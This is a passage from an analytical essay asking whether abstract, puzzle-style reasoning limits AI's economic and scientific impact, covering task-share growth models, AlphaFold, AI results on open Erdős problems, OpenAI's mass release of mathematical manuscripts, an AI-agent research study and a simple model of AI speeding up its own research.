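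Inductive reasoning also isn't always a response to something new. A mechanic who diagnoses an engine fault from a noise is reasoning inductively, but she may have heard the same noise a hundred times, and a model could learn to recognize it from enough recordings. Both sources also describe what people need to do the job, and chess showed that this can be very different from what a machine needs.

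Failures of current AI systems aren't a good measure of $h$ either, since many of those on the Remote Labor Index had more to do with poor graphics or trouble with professional software than with novelty.

In the formula, AI also either does a task completely or doesn't do it at all. In practice, AI could help with tasks it can't do alone, for instance by collecting the facts a manager needs before making an unusual decision. If such help doubled the output of the remaining tasks, it would also double the limit. An economy with $h = 0.1$ and idle workers could then grow to 20 times its starting size instead of 10.

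### Other bottlenecks

A lack of abstraction holds back the economy most when AI lacks nothing else. Jones and Tonetti estimate that computer-based work makes up a third of output. If AI can't do any of the rest because it has no capable robots, the limit is 1.5 at an elasticity of 0.5 with idle workers. If AI also fails at the tenth of computer-based work that requires adaptation, the share it can't do rises from 67% to 70%, and the limit falls only to 1.43.

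The same kind of failure would be much more serious if robots could do all routine physical work. Needing people for a tenth of tasks would then impose a limit of 10 on an economy that otherwise had none. The claim that AI can't transform the economy without abstraction therefore becomes more important as AI's other weaknesses disappear, but it can't explain much of the shortfall while limits in robotics, memory or access to company records hold back far more of the work.

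Some physical work also requires adaptation, so it is hard to assign to one bottleneck. An electrician who opens a wall in an old building may find wiring that matches no plan. A robot would need good hands to do the repair and a way to work out what the previous electrician had done.

### How redesigning work lowers the share

Companies can also change the work so that it needs less adaptation. Jones and Tonetti allow for this by letting people invent new procedures for old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, later with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti also cite elevator operators as an example of work that vanished. Operators once took spoken requests from passengers, and buttons replaced them without anyone having to build a machine that understood speech.

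The same approach can work for unfamiliar cases. Suppose an insurer gets 10,000 claims a year and AI can settle all but 1,000, so $h$ is 10%. These 1,000 claims fall into 100 new types, with ten claims in each. If employees settle one claim of each type and write a rule that AI can apply to the other nine, they handle only 100 claims, and $h$ falls to 1%. With idle workers and an elasticity of 0.5, the limit for a whole economy that worked like this would rise from 10 to 100. Even if settling a claim and writing the rule took five times as long as settling an ordinary claim, $h$ would be 5% and the limit 20.

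This depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that unfamiliar cases come in groups, because a written rule is useless if no similar case follows. The second is that someone or something notices when a claim is unfamiliar. A model that mistakes a new type of claim for an old one will apply the wrong rule, much as GPT-5.5 kept applying ideas from Tetris to games that worked differently. If employees had to check all 10,000 claims for these mistakes, and each check took a twentieth of the time needed to settle a claim, the checks would add as much work as settling 500 claims. Employees would still settle 100 claims themselves, so $h$ would be 6% and the limit would be about 17 instead of 100.

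## Whether research and invention need it most

Most office work resembles something people have done before, so developers can find examples to train on. They can't find examples of discoveries that haven't been made yet, so research ought to require the ability that abstraction puzzles test, if any work does. Research also matters far out of proportion to its small share of employment, because new technology keeps an economy growing after a one-time gain.

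In ARC Prize's December 2025 review, Mike Knoop made this case for paradigm-shifting innovation, but not for all research. He wrote that machines able to produce such innovation through highly efficient adaptation were "still well within the realm of science fiction". But he expected AI to produce new scientific knowledge in fields that its training covers well, and he cited a new result in quantum physics that the physicist Steve Hsu had obtained from a loop of proposing and verifying.

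A machine might transform the world without adapting efficiently to anything, and perhaps without any new theory. For example, it could change the world's power grids by testing ten million compounds and finding a cheap superconductor that works at room temperature. Someone who thinks abstract puzzle-solving is necessary can reply that there are vastly more possible compounds than any laboratory could test, so someone has to decide which ones to test. Whether that decision requires abstraction depends on which part of research it belongs to.

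### Five parts of a research project

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, is a good example because it did only some parts of the research. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory could take months or years. In a 2020 contest whose organizers kept the measured shapes secret, AlphaFold's predictions were often about as accurate as laboratory measurements. DeepMind has since released predictions for over 200 million proteins, and two of its researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

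| Part of research | In AlphaFold's case | Who or what did it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Can one predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids? | Biologists, decades earlier |
| Forming concepts | Two positions that change together across species probably touch in the folded protein | Biologists |
| Searching | Adjusting millions of parameters until the predictions fit known shapes | The training program |
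| Implementing | Designing and coding the network | DeepMind's researchers |
| Checking | Comparing predictions with measured shapes | Software, using decades of laboratory results |

AlphaFold shows that a system can have great scientific value without any general ability to handle unfamiliar problems, since it can't take a grid puzzle as input. Its data covered the problem well and its predictions could be checked reliably, because biologists had measured well over 100,000 protein shapes. But people had already done the first two parts of the work. AlphaFold also hasn't transformed medicine, partly because a new drug still needs years of trials even when the shape of its target is known.

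The last three parts of research suit a loop of proposing, testing and revising. Choosing questions and forming concepts suit it less, because a researcher may not learn for ten years whether a question was worth asking. Mathematics is the best field for seeing how much search can achieve, because computers can check a proof in minutes or hours.

### Sixty-eight open problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 conjectures that nobody had proved or disproved by August 2026. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized all of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open. He judged that if a person solved any of the 68, the result would be publishable in a high-level journal.

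Each conjecture in the test is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A model had to prove or disprove the conjecture without human help. It got one attempt, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It had an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers but no internet access.

GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

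Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and Astra resolved three more conjectures. The five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing, or about $44,000 each. Epoch AI also ran 172 complete attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, and every attempt failed. More searching helped, but most of the problems remained unsolved at these budgets.

These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a proof and still fail to write it in Lean. An earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of the extra length came from a known result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

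Easier open problems need less insight. In *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search*, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an elaborate AI agent on 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems, and it resolved nine. A basic agent that only alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean also resolved these nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements covered only seven problems, that the agent settled some of these only in part, and that nobody had selected the 353 for importance.

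Astra's most famous result looks less like trial and error. Erdős's problem 1, from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} works, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of $n$ numbers can't fall below some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Powers of 2 give a fraction of 1/2, and mathematicians had reduced it to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be made arbitrarily small.

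Lean could reject a faulty proof of this, but it couldn't supply the sequence of matrices from which Astra built the sets. Astra must have had some way of finding a promising construction, and its cheaper successful attempt used only $405 of computing. Bloom then reworked the argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural, so a person did some of the work of forming concepts after the proof was found.

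By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### What checkers have confirmed about OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, mostly the work of an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough.

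*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analysed the release four days later. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems (about 234, or 6% of all the problems the model had attempted) and solutions to special cases of another 27%. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42% of the results. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model wasn't mainly testing cases until one disproved a conjecture.

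OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of one wrong sign, and revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors that may be serious. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is worried about the proofs that were not checked in Lean, which are the majority.

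Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people also have to check that the statement expresses the original problem. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed this for the formalized results. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found a different mismatch in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the Lean code didn't correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper, although Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem.

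The release is still strong evidence that AI can do original mathematics, even if many more proofs fail. But a correct proof contributes less to later research if nobody can follow it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor.

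### New concepts and new questions

Some of the most impressive results build on concepts people already had. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists accepted it in November after checking that the Lean statement matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof extends techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes ten people like Balaban would have solved it by the 1990s.

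The second half of the problem, the mass gap, is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten sees no comparable earlier work for AI to build on there, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". His prediction helps separate searching from forming concepts. If AI soon solves the mass gap, a lack of human groundwork will be a much weaker reason to expect AI to fail on other problems.

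Other results make the line between search and concepts harder to draw. One of the October papers shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how regularly prime numbers occur, has no zeros in a certain region. By the paper's own description, it made two existing methods compatible. Yet the number theorist Frank Calegari said that no one had imagined proving such a result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis itself. Another paper concerns whether any algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. Earlier efforts had stalled because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions in the required way, and the new proof avoids having to. (It relies on two other results from the same release that nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.)

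Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to that problem. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. This could be called recombination, as could much celebrated human work. Anyone who counts every such result as search should say in advance what would count as a new concept.

There is less evidence about choosing questions. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark tests solving problems, not finding them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the statement of a crucial lemma (an intermediate result) is often much harder than proving it.

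The October release may contain some evidence that AI can find questions too. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the problems, which were very specific or went against what experts believed, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, posing thousands of questions and keeping the answerable ones is easier than picking the one that opens up a field.

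### Research with no proof to check

Most research has nothing like Lean. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the main questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about how a model that works with tables of data can detect that new data no longer resemble the old.

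For each question, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for computing. Researchers who had spent months on the same questions for their own papers then scored the agent's two papers from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering except for one fault in the harness, which people had to fix. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing computers and wrote up the results. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

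The agents also began with hypotheses much like the original authors', but they abandoned good ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap".

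Generalizing from too little evidence is almost the opposite of failing a grid puzzle. A puzzle solver has to find a general rule from three examples, and the designer has made sure that one exists. There is no such guarantee in research, so a good researcher also has to know when three examples are too few. An agent could therefore be excellent at the puzzles and still leap to conclusions in research.

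Other failures look more like a lack of flexibility. The agents sent their drafts to an AI reviewer, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never rethought their approach. This resembles the ARC-AGI-3 game in which an older Claude model kept clicking around on the basis of a wrong theory. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on that benchmark, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the research tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, it failed in much the same ways. Both models were bad at unfamiliar games and at open-ended research, as we would expect if the necessity claim were true.

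But the agents were also bad at things that have little to do with abstraction. Both Opus agents left more than half of their model budget unspent and went over the conference's nine-page limit. The researchers disagree about whether to blame poor creativity, poor judgment or fixation on early ideas. The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI system had written the papers. The study is good evidence that these agents couldn't do this kind of research, but weak evidence about why they failed.

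### Whether AI research can speed itself up

AI companies report much faster progress in their own laboratories. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that this claim does not appear in the 81-page technical document released with the model.

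Such claims can be true even if agents are poor at open-ended research. A lot of AI development consists of improving a number, such as how fast a model trains, and agents have already beaten experts at several such tasks. Kirgis and colleagues admit they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. If most of it isn't, AI could greatly speed up AI research without choosing good research questions.

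The 26% also doesn't mean that research has become 26% faster. If Claude did a representative 26% of the work instantly, and people did the remaining 74% one step after another as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast ($1/0.74$).

Forecasts of explosive progress, such as those by Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) and Cunningham and colleagues (2026), suppose that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves. Better AI would then produce still better AI. Whether such a feedback loop sustains itself depends on two quantities. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability makes research $s$ times as fast, but that the next doubling takes $d$ times as much research because the easy improvements have gone. Then

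$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = \frac{d}{s}$$

If the first doubling takes 12 months, $d$ is 1.3 and $s$ is 1.5, the next two take about 10.4 and 9 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If $s$ is only 1.2, they take 13 and 14 months, and the loop fades. (The numbers are invented, and real research also needs chips and electricity, which faster thinking doesn't supply.)

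If AI never learned to choose questions or form concepts, and those tasks made up 20% of research, then research could go at most five times as fast, however good AI became at the rest. With $d$ at 1.3, the eighth doubling of AI's ability would take at least 15 months, longer than the first, but by then its ability would already have grown 128-fold. If people always had to do 74% of the work, the third doubling would take at least that long, when AI's ability had grown only fourfold.

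The loop could therefore produce a very large change before a missing ability ends it. The necessity claim holds by this route only if a lack of abstraction limits a large share of research from the start, or if the early doublings have little value outside the laboratory.

### Astra leads on both the puzzles and the open problems

GPT-6 Astra did best on the Erdős problems and almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 in one of its two test set-ups. These results can't show whether the ability to work out unfamiliar games is what lets it solve open problems, because Astra was also the newest of the models and may have had more training in mathematics.

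Astra's lead of two solutions to none is also small. If Astra and Sol were equally good and had solved two problems between them, Astra would have solved both about a quarter of the time. The repeated attempts are stronger evidence that Astra is better. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, so an equally strong model would be very unlikely to have missed both.

Mathematical training might even explain the puzzle score. ARC Prize saw Astra turn games into logical rules, a skill that practice with formal proofs could plausibly teach.

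Earlier models show a less consistent link between puzzle-solving and mathematical research. Fable 5.1 solves 90% of ARC-AGI-2 but none of the Erdős problems. Sol did poorly on ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI credits it with proving the cycle double cover conjecture. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Sol and Fable also both proved, in ordinary chat windows, that nonsofic groups exist (roughly, algebraic structures that shuffles of finite sets can't approximate). OpenAI had announced that result in August as one of ten by Astra.

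Sol is capable of some abstraction, however. The Algorithmic Bridge, drawing on ARC Prize's analysis, reports that Sol almost always worked out a game's core mechanics and failed later, when it had to plan. Sol and Fable also had an advantage with nonsofic groups. Research is difficult partly because researchers don't know whether a problem is solvable, and Astra's success had already shown that this one was.

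A developer could test the explanations by training two versions of the same model with equal amounts of computing, one on thousands of invented games and the other on formal proofs, and then giving both the same open problems. If training on games improved the results, the ability that puzzles test probably helps with mathematics. If only training on proofs improved them, and that version got no better at games, the verifier was enough to explain the improvement.

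The experiment would need problems that models sometimes solve. Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent proved 44 of 492 conjectures (9%) from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A set of that size would reveal a rise to 14%, though many of the conjectures may not matter much. The researchers would also have to exclude any conjectures whose proofs had since appeared in training data.

This still wouldn't test how well models choose questions. To test that, researchers could repeat the NeurIPS test with models of about the same age but very different puzzle scores, such as Astra and Grok 4.7, which scored 10% on ARC-AGI-3. Software could remind both agents how much time and money they had left, so that careless budgeting didn't hide the difference. If Grok's papers were as good as Astra's, skill at unfamiliar games would seem to matter little for this kind of research. If only Astra's were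 good enough to accept, the researchers would still have to rule out that Astra knew more about AI.
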